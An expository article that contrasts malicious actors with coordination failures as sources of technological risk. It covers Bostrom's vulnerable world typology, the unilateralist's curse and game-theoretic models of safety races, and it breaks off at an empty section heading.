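# Coordination failure and malicious actors as sources of technological risk

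## What the two explanations say and how to tell them apart

A new technology can do great harm in two ways. Someone may use it to cause harm deliberately, or people may cause harm that none of them wants because rivals, markets or the lack of an enforceable agreement make the dangerous choice sensible for each of them individually. Philosophers, political scientists and engineers have applied both explanations to nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). The two explanations call for different responses. If a few bad people are the problem, the obvious response is to find them and keep dangerous technology out of their hands. But removing any one person changes little when the problem is incentives, because the successor will face the same ones.

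Two events of early 2018 illustrate the difference between deliberate harm and harm nobody intended. In March, extortionists attacked the city of Atlanta's computers with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), cites the attack as evidence that some hackers will cut off a city's vital services for money. Around the same time, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. Engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake, though commentators first blamed its vision system. Later investigations, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. The engineers feared that an overly sensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure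 to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

### The terms

A malicious actor is a person, group or state that intends a harm, or would accept great losses to bring it about. Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm. An accident is unintended harm caused by error or malfunction. A coordination failure occurs when each party responds sensibly to its own incentives, but the outcome is worse for all or most of them than one they could reach together.

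Structural risk is broader than coordination failure. It comes from the incentives and relations among actors rather than from one actor's malice or mistake. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of society-wide risks from AI, lists the crash under "diffusion of responsibility" because no single institution had created what caused the harm. The crash was structural but not a coordination failure, since it did not result from the companies considering a joint agreement and failing to reach it.

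Whether a harm results from a coordination failure depends largely on who counts as a party. Suppose two companies skip their safety tests and the public bears the damage. Both companies may be content with this. The damage is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it, and the dispute over it is a distributive conflict, a struggle between those who gain and those who lose from a policy. Calling this a coordination failure would suggest that everyone involved shares an interest in stopping, but the companies might have to give something up. The label fits better if a disaster would hurt the companies too, or if each would rather run the tests and skips them only because the other does.

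### How two sensible parties reach an outcome both dislike

The standard model of such a trap is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies are in a race, where being first brings an advantage and caution slows a company down. Each can test its product fully or cut the tests. The numbers below rank the results from each company's point of view, with company A's payoff first.

| | B tests fully | B cuts tests |
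|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts tests** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests fully, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by cutting. A therefore gains a point by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both cut and end with 1, when they could have had 3 each by testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form as T > R > P > S: the temptation to defect alone (4) exceeds the reward for joint cooperation (3), which exceeds the punishment for joint defection (1), which exceeds the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0).

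The argument requires each company to know only its own payoffs. It holds even if the companies trust each other, judge each other correctly and understand the danger. A warning that convinces both of them that untested products are risky will therefore not change what they do unless it also changes the order of their payoffs.

If the payoff for being the only one to cut falls from 4 to 2, perhaps because customers avoid the untested product, the game becomes what game theorists call a stag hunt. A now prefers to test if B tests (3 against 2) but still prefers to cut if B cuts (1 against 0). If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, testing brings 3*p* on average and cutting brings 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so testing is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. In this game, reassurance matters a great deal, and so does verification, the means by which parties can check that the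 others keep an agreement.

Repeating the game can also give companies a reason to test. Suppose the payoffs are the original ones, and each company tests until it catches the other cutting, then cuts in every later round. If there is a chance *d* of a further round after each one, a company that always tests can expect 3/(1 − *d*) in total, and one that cuts from the start can expect 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Testing is at least as good whenever *d* is one third or more. But this works only if each company can see what the other did and can punish it in a later round, which is impossible after a catastrophe that ends the game.

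Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, draws from this literature five conditions for diagnosing the trap: (1) there are several independent actors; (2) each faces a choice that can harm the others; (3) the harmful option is better for the actor whatever the others do; (4) everyone would be better off if all refrained than if none did; and (5) enforcement is hard. The third and fourth conditions together guarantee a single stable outcome that is worse for everyone than joint restraint. People who talk casually of a "race" tend to assume these two conditions hold. If a company expects to win and prefers winning to joint restraint, the fourth condition fails, so the situation is not a coordination failure, though the company may still be a danger.

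In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures make other states less secure and lead them to respond in kind. Dasdan points out that the political scientist Robert Jervis analyzed this both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, a state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the others to do the same.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's paper covers both malice and incentives in one framework. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and it cannot put back a ball once drawn.

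The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. Stated more exactly: if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means at least the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is the present world order, and it has three features:

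1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably intercept an individual or small group that sets out to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
2. **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems among states, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. **Diverse motivations.** Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

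Weak policing makes the apocalyptic residual dangerous, and weak governance does the same for the self-interested majority. Bostrom's two remedies, much stronger policing and much stronger global governance, follow from these two causes, as does most of his four-part typology of vulnerabilities.

**Type 1, "easy nukes."** Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had also found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In this scenario, the secret would have leaked eventually, and people motivated by hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity would have destroyed many cities. Some small fraction of people would choose any act, however immoral or self-defeating, so the number of attacks depends on how many people have the means. Bostrom finds it plausible that no threat would deter some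 group larger than one person in a million, which is more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. An attack that is harder to carry out can be just as dangerous if it is more destructive. Most cities would probably survive if a five-person team needed a year to make one small nuclear device, but civilization probably would not survive if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release.

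**Type 2a, "safe first strike."** By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely because an enemy could not expect to find all their missile submarines. If some technology had made the submarines easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first would have suffered relatively little damage, and the other would have been destroyed. Even a government that wanted only safety would then have had a strong reason to attack. The danger comes from a few powerful actors and the incentives they face.

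In **Type 2b, "worse global warming,"** no single actor can do the damage alone. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, the world would face 15 or 20 degrees Celsius of warming instead of the roughly three now expected. Many people would each have reason to emit a little, and their combined emissions would ruin everyone. The temptation grows with the number of actors. Suppose an action earns the actor 1 unit and does 10 units of harm, spread evenly over everyone. In a group of two, the actor bears 5 units of the harm and abstains, but in a group of a thousand, the actor bears only 0.01 units and goes ahead. Each may also hope to free ride, enjoying a safe climate while others cut their emissions. Bostrom considers an action that devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it, and guesses that a private saving of less than 1 percent of annual income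 would tempt that many people.

In Bostrom's **Type 0** scenario, "surprising strangelets," a high-energy physics experiment sets off a process that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists who have analyzed this possibility consider the chance completely negligible. Bostrom uses it as an example of people who take ordinary care and turn out to be wrong.

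Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not argue that it is true. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even under the default condition. Evidence cannot settle the matter in the usual way, because the claim covers all possible future technologies and the danger of each depends on which others exist. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines. The typology is easier to defend than the hypothesis because it sorts harms by who would cause them and why, and this is as useful for a fire that destroys one district as for the end of civilization.

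### The replacement test

Type 1 differs from both forms of Type 2 in the kind of person who would do the damage. Bostrom writes that "only an actor with quite unusual values" would blow up a city at great personal sacrifice and risk. By contrast, incentives that appeal to "normally-motivated actors" favor launching a first strike in the imagined standoff or burning cheap fuel. If only one in a million of the actors able to launch a first strike would choose to, it would not be very alarming for a handful to have that ability.

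Given this contrast, one can ask of any harm whether a person with ordinary motives would do the same in the same position. If so, the position explains the harm, and if not, something unusual about the person does. This question can be called the replacement test, although Bostrom does not use the phrase.

The Atlanta attack fits the malice explanation, because most people with the skill to lock a city's computers do not do it. But the attackers were less extreme than the apocalyptic residual, since they wanted money, and people who want money can usually be deterred. Bostrom expects far fewer people to be willing to use nuclear weapons than to hack maliciously. The Uber case fits coordination failure, because an engineer who just wanted to keep a job in a unit that might close could well have switched off the brake.

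One weakness of the test is that it can mistake unusual judgment for malice. This can happen under what Bostrom and two co-authors elsewhere named the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many well-meaning actors can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all, so the action happens too often. Suppose 50 scientists know a dangerous secret and each has an independent 5 percent chance of judging that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite the government's legal challenge, and the article's writer argued that secrecy itself was the danger. Most people in that position would have kept quiet, so a careless use of the test would class the writer as malicious. The writer's judgment was unusual but the motive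 was not, so the test needs separate questions about each.

People's motives also affect which positions they hold. The head of a risky project may hold the post because more cautious candidates never wanted it, in which case an "ordinarily motivated person in the same position" may be someone who would never have got there. Ordinary motivation varies too. Bostrom remarks that the "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming between governments that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do.

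Perhaps the most serious weakness of the test is that it takes an actor's position as given. Unlike a motorist, who cannot change the incentives that make driving attractive, a dominant company or a great power can often change the incentives it faces by lobbying, setting standards, or moving first. When such an actor says that anyone in its position would do the same, it may be right, but it leaves out that it helped create that position. This allows for a third account of technological danger, in which most of the danger comes from a few powerful institutions that are neither malicious nor helpless.

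### When an accident is a coordination failure

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project to build an atomic bomb, realized that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, confirmed this. In 1954, however, scientists miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. They expected 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15 because lithium-7, which they had assumed would contribute no energy, contributed more than the lithium-6 they were counting on. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

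Bostrom combines the two episodes in an imaginary one named "Castle Bravissimo." The atmosphere really can ignite, the scientists overlook this as easily as they overlooked the lithium-7, and humanity dies out in 1945. Nobody intended this, so it looks like a pure accident. Bostrom then supposes that careful work had put the chance of ignition at 1 percent, and that ten more years of study would have settled whether it could happen. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany might not, and they might have accepted the risk to keep Hitler from a nuclear monopoly. In this version the catastrophe is still unintended, but the strategic situation pushed the leaders into risking it. Bostrom therefore classes it with the first strike, as a Type 2a vulnerability in which the harm is probabilistic.

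Bostrom therefore requires that the disaster in a true Type 0 case result from bad luck and "not coordination failure." In such a case, even well-coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead because they believed the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. A second test, alongside the replacement test, is to ask whether the actors would still have gone ahead if they had been able to make binding agreements with one another.

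| Vulnerability | Who acts | Would an ordinarily motivated person do the same? | Would the actors go ahead even if they could bind one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, easy nukes | A few among the many who hold the means | No | Yes, they want the harm |
| Type 2a, safe first strike | A few powerful states | Yes | No |
| Type 2b, worse global warming | A great many people, each adding a little | Yes | No |
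| Type 0, surprising strangelets | Ordinarily careful experts | Yes | Yes, in the mistaken belief that it is worth it |

The replacement test is enough to separate malice from everything else. Telling a coordination failure from an honest mistake also requires the second question, and its answer is seldom clear in real cases. Bostrom concedes this even for the strangelet example, since countries compete for prestige by funding large physics experiments, and the officials who fund them may care more about scientific curiosity, and less about risk, than the public that pays.

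### What a split into misuse and accidents leaves out

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected to the common practice of dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. They argued that both categories focus attention on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the system or the system that went wrong. Policies then target that step, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous tools, and punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

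They therefore add a third perspective, structure, which differs from the other two in what an analyst imagines changing to reduce the risk. An analyst of misuse imagines a malicious individual with other motives or less access, and an analyst of accidents imagines a more patient or competent engineer. A structural analyst suspects that changing any one agent would leave the risk about the same. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is the European railway system of 1914, which ran as designed and was not misused. Its interlocking timetables required governments to mobilize fast and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this helped turn a set of largely defensive decisions into a world war.

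Technology can change the situation that decision-makers face, as the railways may have done, and as AI might if it helped states locate each other's hidden nuclear forces. The situation also shapes how people build and use technology, as it did at Uber. Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary quoted by Zwetsloot and Dafoe, expressed the preference of a player in a stag hunt when he said that the United States would take the path to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it found itself at a disadvantage.

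A later definition of structural harm is similar to the replacement test but can classify the same case differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, limits the term to harms among many agents that changing one person's behavior, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. The Uber crash hardly qualifies under that definition, since a single decision to leave the brake on would have saved the victim. It easily qualifies under the replacement test, since different engineers under the same pressure might also have turned the brake off. The DeepMind definition helps identify how this crash could have been avoided, but the replacement test is a better guide to whether another will happen.

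### Mixed causes, and what "accident" can hide

Most disasters do not fit neatly under one explanation. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone helped to write, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a separate category of risks. On this view it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural, though one can ask how much incentives contribute to a given danger. In a comment below the post, its author added that things can go wrong because of bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three. One could sort cases by which cause "mostly" applies, but it is unclear what "mostly" would mean. Official usage has moved the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks under misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and states that these categories are neither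 exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

Malice and coordination failure can even depend on each other to cause harm. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, every state would have to police its laboratories almost perfectly, and a state that declined to do so would expose all the others. A malicious person could then carry out an attack because governments had failed to coordinate.

*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) argues that both terms mislead about blame, because "accident" absolves the people who develop and deploy a dangerous technology, who should have known better and in some cases surely did, while "misuse" suggests a supervillain. Krueger holds that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

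Several researchers who replied to the post defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah, the lead author of the Google DeepMind plan, observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes noted that the US president's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. They have the better argument about the word. Shah's point is also a warning about structural explanations, which can excuse people at least as thoroughly as "accident" does. But Krueger mainly objected to using the pair of terms as if they covered everything, and that objection holds. Byrnes agreed that the pair is a poor one and offered a case that neither term fits, in which two countries at war each use AI systems that do what their generals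 ask, and between them the systems wipe out humanity.

The distinction between intended and unintended harm is still useful. Byrnes reports that newcomers tend to assume a warning about catastrophe must be about villains, and the distinction helps to correct them. It also helps in choosing a remedy. Another participant in that discussion gave the example of gun deaths, where better safety protocols help when someone mistakes a real gun for a prop, laws and security help against school shootings, and better international relations help against war. Shah and colleagues likewise divide AI risks by the factors that call for different countermeasures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) pairs intentional harm with measures such as customer checks and stronger security, and unintentional harm with accountability and the study of past failures. But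 intent alone is too coarse a guide, because it groups a company that cuts its tests under competitive pressure with one whose sensor fails without warning.

### Between malice and entrapment

One participant in the discussion of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* described the finer scale that criminal law uses. Intent is at the top, followed by oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect of something else the actor wants. Recklessness is next and means that the actor knew there was a chance of harm, while negligence means that the actor should have known. Harm is an accident only at the bottom of the scale, where nobody could have expected the actor to know. Most of what Krueger complains about falls in the middle, as does the category that Critch and Russell call "willful indifference," in which the makers of a technology anticipate harm as a side effect of seeking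 profit or influence and allow it.

The legal scale measures what an actor knew and wanted, but not whether the actor was trapped, which depends on how much room it had to act differently. Two companies that release the same product, knowing it could kill, are both reckless. If one could have delayed for a month while losing little, it was indifferent. If the other would have lost its market to a rival whose product had the same defect, its caution would have saved nobody, and it comes close to the trapped player in the prisoner's dilemma. Telling them apart requires asking what each company would have lost by holding back and whether that would have reduced the harm.

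The answer can differ from one level of an organization to the next. For the engineers at Uber, leaving emergency braking on might have meant a poor demonstration and perhaps the end of their unit. The company's leaders, who were a source of the pressure on the engineers, could have judged the unit on safety or given it more time. The same crash can therefore involve something close to entrapment among the engineers and something close to indifference among the leaders.

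## Mathematical models of malicious use and of racing

Bostrom's types sort dangers by who acts and why, but they don't show how large each danger is or which change would reduce it most. Several researchers have used small mathematical models to study these questions. Some models are based on the number of people who could cause a disaster on their own, and others describe teams or companies that neglect safety to win. Most of the inputs are guesses, but the models show which guesses matter and how much changing one of them affects the danger.

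### A civilization that many people could end

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, asks how long a civilization would last once many of its members had the means to destroy it. The model's two parameters are *E*, the number of actors (individuals, groups or states) with such means, and *P*, each actor's annual chance of triggering a catastrophe. Sotos assumes that *P* is the same for every actor, that the actors behave independently, and that the first catastrophe ends civilization.

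A single actor gets through a year without a trigger with probability 1 − *P*. All *E* actors do so with probability (1 − *P*)^*E* for one year and (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*) for *y* years. Setting the latter equal to one half gives the median survival time, *y* = ln 0.5 / (*E* ln(1 − *P*)). When *P* is small, ln(1 − *P*) is almost exactly −*P*, and ln 0.5 is about −0.7, so the median is about 0.7/(*EP*). The risk then depends only on the product of *E* and *P*, so a thousand people with a yearly chance of one in a million each are as dangerous as a million people with a chance of one in a billion each.

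Sotos puts *E* at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, because hardly anyone else could build and deliver enough nuclear weapons. An engineered microbe would spread by itself, so biotechnology could raise *E* enormously. To guess how much, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for work on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. The search found about 585,000 papers listing some 1.56 million author names, of which 179,765 appeared on five or more papers. Sotos uses this last figure as a proxy for the number of people who could exploit a civilization-ending genetic technique if somebody found one.

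If *E* is 180,000 and *P* is one in ten million, a value Sotos uses in one example, then *EP* is 0.018 and the median survival time is about 39 years. The chance of destruction reaches 1 percent after seven months and 5 percent after about three years. Cutting either parameter a hundredfold raises the median to about 3,900 years if *E* then stays constant, but most of that gain disappears if the number of capable people keeps growing. With growth of 2 percent a year, Sotos's formula gives a median of about 220 years with the cut and 29 years without it.

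### Testing the numbers

The count of authors is not necessarily a maximum, although Sotos calls it one because some people publish under more than one name. Two researchers who share a name count as one, and an author with eight papers, four under each of two spellings, is not counted at all. A bigger problem is that the count measures experience with genetic techniques, whereas *E* should include only people who could both make a weapon and deliver it on a scale that ends civilization. Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer artificial organisms.

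A newer estimate can be used to check both parameters. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers attacks in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could engineer viruses, with a 90 percent interval from 23,000 to 405,000. The estimated share who would try in a given year ranges from about three in ten million among biologists with laboratory doctorates to one in a hundred million among people without a science degree. Righetti also estimates that one attempt in five would start an epidemic and that the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.15 percent. These two figures imply 0.0075 attempts a year, or about one a year for every twelve million capable people.

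Both figures are surprisingly close to the ones in the worked example, but the two estimates differ on the consequences. Sotos assumes that the first trigger ends civilization, while Righetti's central estimate for an attack that takes off is 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The count of biologists is therefore a smaller weakness in Sotos's calculation than the premise that each of them could obtain a weapon of unlimited effect.

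*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) instead extrapolates from past attacks. Among chemical and biological attacks, those that kill ten times as many people are about a third as common. If this pattern held at every scale, an attack would have a 0.000014 chance of killing more than five billion people. At one attack a year, that is less than a thousandth of the 0.018 in the example. The calculation is labeled "naive" with good reason, because it extrapolates from small attacks across many orders of magnitude. Unlike Sotos, who assumes that a new technique has already broken the pattern, it also assumes that none will.

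The independence assumption also makes the outlook too pessimistic. Whatever keeps one biologist from mass murder, such as good policing, a decent life or the difficulty of the task, probably restrains the others too. If *P* is equally likely to be one in ten million for everybody or one in a billion for everybody, putting the average into the formula gives about a one in 9,000 chance of surviving a thousand years with 180,000 people. Calculating the chance of survival for each case and then averaging gives 42 percent, most of which comes from the case where *P* is one in a billion.

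Sotos includes every reason for a trigger in *P*, among them greed, hatred and mental illness but also stupidity, ineptitude and designs that do not fail safely. In one of Sotos's scenarios, a million hospital employees write genetic programs for individual patients and package them in viruses every working day. Keeping the risk to civilization at 1 percent over ten years would then require *P* to be below one in a billion. Mistakes could easily contribute more to *P* than malice in this scenario. If they made up nine tenths of *P*, screening out all malicious staff would lengthen a median of 39 years only to 43.

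### Few strong actors or many weak ones

Sotos gives everyone who counts toward *E* the same chance of carrying out an attack. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) dropped that assumption for biological attacks in *Who Should We Fear More*. In their model, an actor must complete a chain of *N* steps. In *Who shapes global risk?*, the forum writer FJehn (2026) describes these as having the idea, developing and testing it, evading capture, and scaling it up to the whole world. An actor's chance of passing each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones.

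As an invented example of how the chain works, suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10 percent chance of passing any step, and ten strong actors each have a 90 percent chance. If an attack takes two steps, about 100 weak actors and 8 strong ones are expected to succeed. With four steps the expected numbers are 1 and 6.6, and with six they are 0.01 and 5.3. Each added step reduces the expected number of successes by 90 percent for weak actors but only 10 percent for strong ones.

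Sandberg and Nelson accordingly conclude that if an attack did occur, its perpetrator would probably be powerful, but that weak actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit on who succeeds. For Sotos's pool of authors, five papers on genetics may show that someone could pass the laboratory steps, but not that they could evade the police. Technology that removes a step can also change the likely culprit. In Righetti's main scenario, AI systems coach people through both laboratory work and the planning of an attack. The number who could engineer a virus then rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to about 1 percent. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the estimates arrived at a similar rise, from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

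FJehn concludes from the risk chain that most of the present danger from malicious actors depends on their place inside institutions that concentrate resources. The model supports this only in part, because it compares actors who have already decided to attack and does not measure how many powerful people have made that decision. If only one in a million people would make it, a few hundred powerful people may well include none. FJehn also holds that large institutions endanger the world mostly unintentionally, because they seek profit and face competition. Evidence for that has to come from models and histories of institutions rather than from a model of attackers.

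### Good intentions with the same arithmetic

Nearly the same formula that describes Sotos's potential destroyers can also describe a group of well-meaning people under the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) traces the curse to errors of judgment. Suppose an action's true value, *V*, is negative, but each of *N* agents sees only an estimate, *V* plus a random error. An agent acts by mistake if the error is large enough to make the estimate positive. If each agent makes this mistake with probability *p*, at least one acts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, as in the earlier example of the 50 scientists.

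If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value *V* is −1, a single agent wrongly decides to act about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50 percent with four agents and 58 percent with five. This happens even if the agents are unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to rise further above the truth as the group grows, although the average gets closer to it. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin had one or two dozen rabbits shipped to Australia, reportedly remarking that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. The rabbits went on to strip the vegetation from large areas of the country.

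In Sotos's formula *Ey* plays the role of *N*, so a long record of harm by lone individuals would not be enough to tell whether they were malicious or merely optimistic. Greater harm makes optimists less likely to act by mistake, but it does not deter someone who wants the harm. If *V* is −3 instead of −1, an agent's chance of error falls from 16 percent to 0.13 percent, and the chance that any of five agents will act is less than 1 percent. The curse is therefore strongest for actions that are only somewhat bad, unless the number of agents is enormous. With 180,000 agents, even an error rate of 0.13 percent makes it practically certain that someone will act.

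The remedies also differ, because background checks don't stop people who mean well. Such people may, however, be willing to adjust their own behavior. Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less ready to act, by enough to cancel the bias. One way is to ask what the action would be worth if one's own estimate were the most optimistic in the group. In an example where the true value and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1, an agent acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimate is above zero. With two agents the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. The agents could also take a vote, or let the tallest of them decide, which removes the bias because height is unrelated to optimism. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on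 guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

An obvious objection to restraint is that mavericks who ignored their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that earlier scholars were so deferential that a push toward independence did them good. Science now rewards those who publish first, so that deference has probably weakened. The argument is plausible, but it makes the case for restraint depend on how deferential a profession already is.

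*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a later forum post, argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a collective action problem that affects all agents. The original paper agrees that fully rational agents would escape it by raising their thresholds for acting, even without talking to each other. How often real people do this is an empirical question. The curse can also work in reverse. When every signatory must ratify a treaty, the most pessimistic government decides for all, and a good agreement can fail even though nobody acted in bad faith.

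### A race in which nobody wants the disaster

Unlike in the curse, the danger in the model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) comes from competition between the agents. The paper is about AI, but the model fits any race where the first to finish gains a large advantage.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c* drawn uniformly from 0 to μ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions), and the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions.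 When μ is small, even a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected gain from the cut is ε*se*/μ. The cut also adds a chance ε of disaster, which matters only if the team would have won anyway, so the expected harm is ε/*n*. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its choice alone, the expected gain equals the expected harm, so *se*/μ = 1/*n* and *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, no team gains by cutting safety, and every team takes full precautions.

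With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the probability rises to 80 percent. Extra teams increase the risk because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, while the advantage it gains from a small cut in safety stays the same. With two teams and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls to zero. The table gives the probability of disaster for μ = 1 under all three assumptions about what the teams know.

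| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are therefore careful, while weak teams take risks because they would otherwise almost certainly lose. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a similar pattern among human players, for whom falling behind made unsafe choices more common. In the model, when only weak teams take risks and skill matters a great deal, adding competitors can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely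 to be weak. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 6, for example, the probability of disaster is 2.1 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five.

When all capabilities are public, the best team always wins, and its safety level *s* depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. That would be worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. A close race is therefore dangerous even between two very able teams. With private information, the winner is risky only if every team is weak, so the danger fades much faster as skill becomes more important than it does with public information.

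Ignorance is safest in all the cases in the table. Armstrong and colleagues call this counterintuitive and treat it as an example of people being better off not knowing something.

### What the race owes to enmity

Besides ambition and a dangerous technology, a race of this kind requires each team to think it bad for a rival to win. If this enmity, *e*, is zero, winning is worth nothing extra, so no team has a reason to take less than full precautions if the others take them. In the formulas for no information and for public information, the danger approaches zero as *e* does. With private information, some danger remains. For two teams and μ = 1, it approaches one third, because a team that becomes more careful may then lose to a weaker team that is even more careless. In that case, even slight enmity can keep the teams racing, and the reason to race disappears only when *e* is exactly zero.

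Enmity, *e*, covers everything a team loses when another team wins, whether or not it hates its rivals. A company with no ill will toward its competitors still has a high *e* if the winner takes the whole market. So does a government that believes a rival's victory would endanger the world. Agreeing in advance to share the winnings would lower *e*, just as friendship would. The model only allows values of *e* up to 1. Above that, a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, and it would be hard to distinguish from a malicious actor.

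### Newer models of racing

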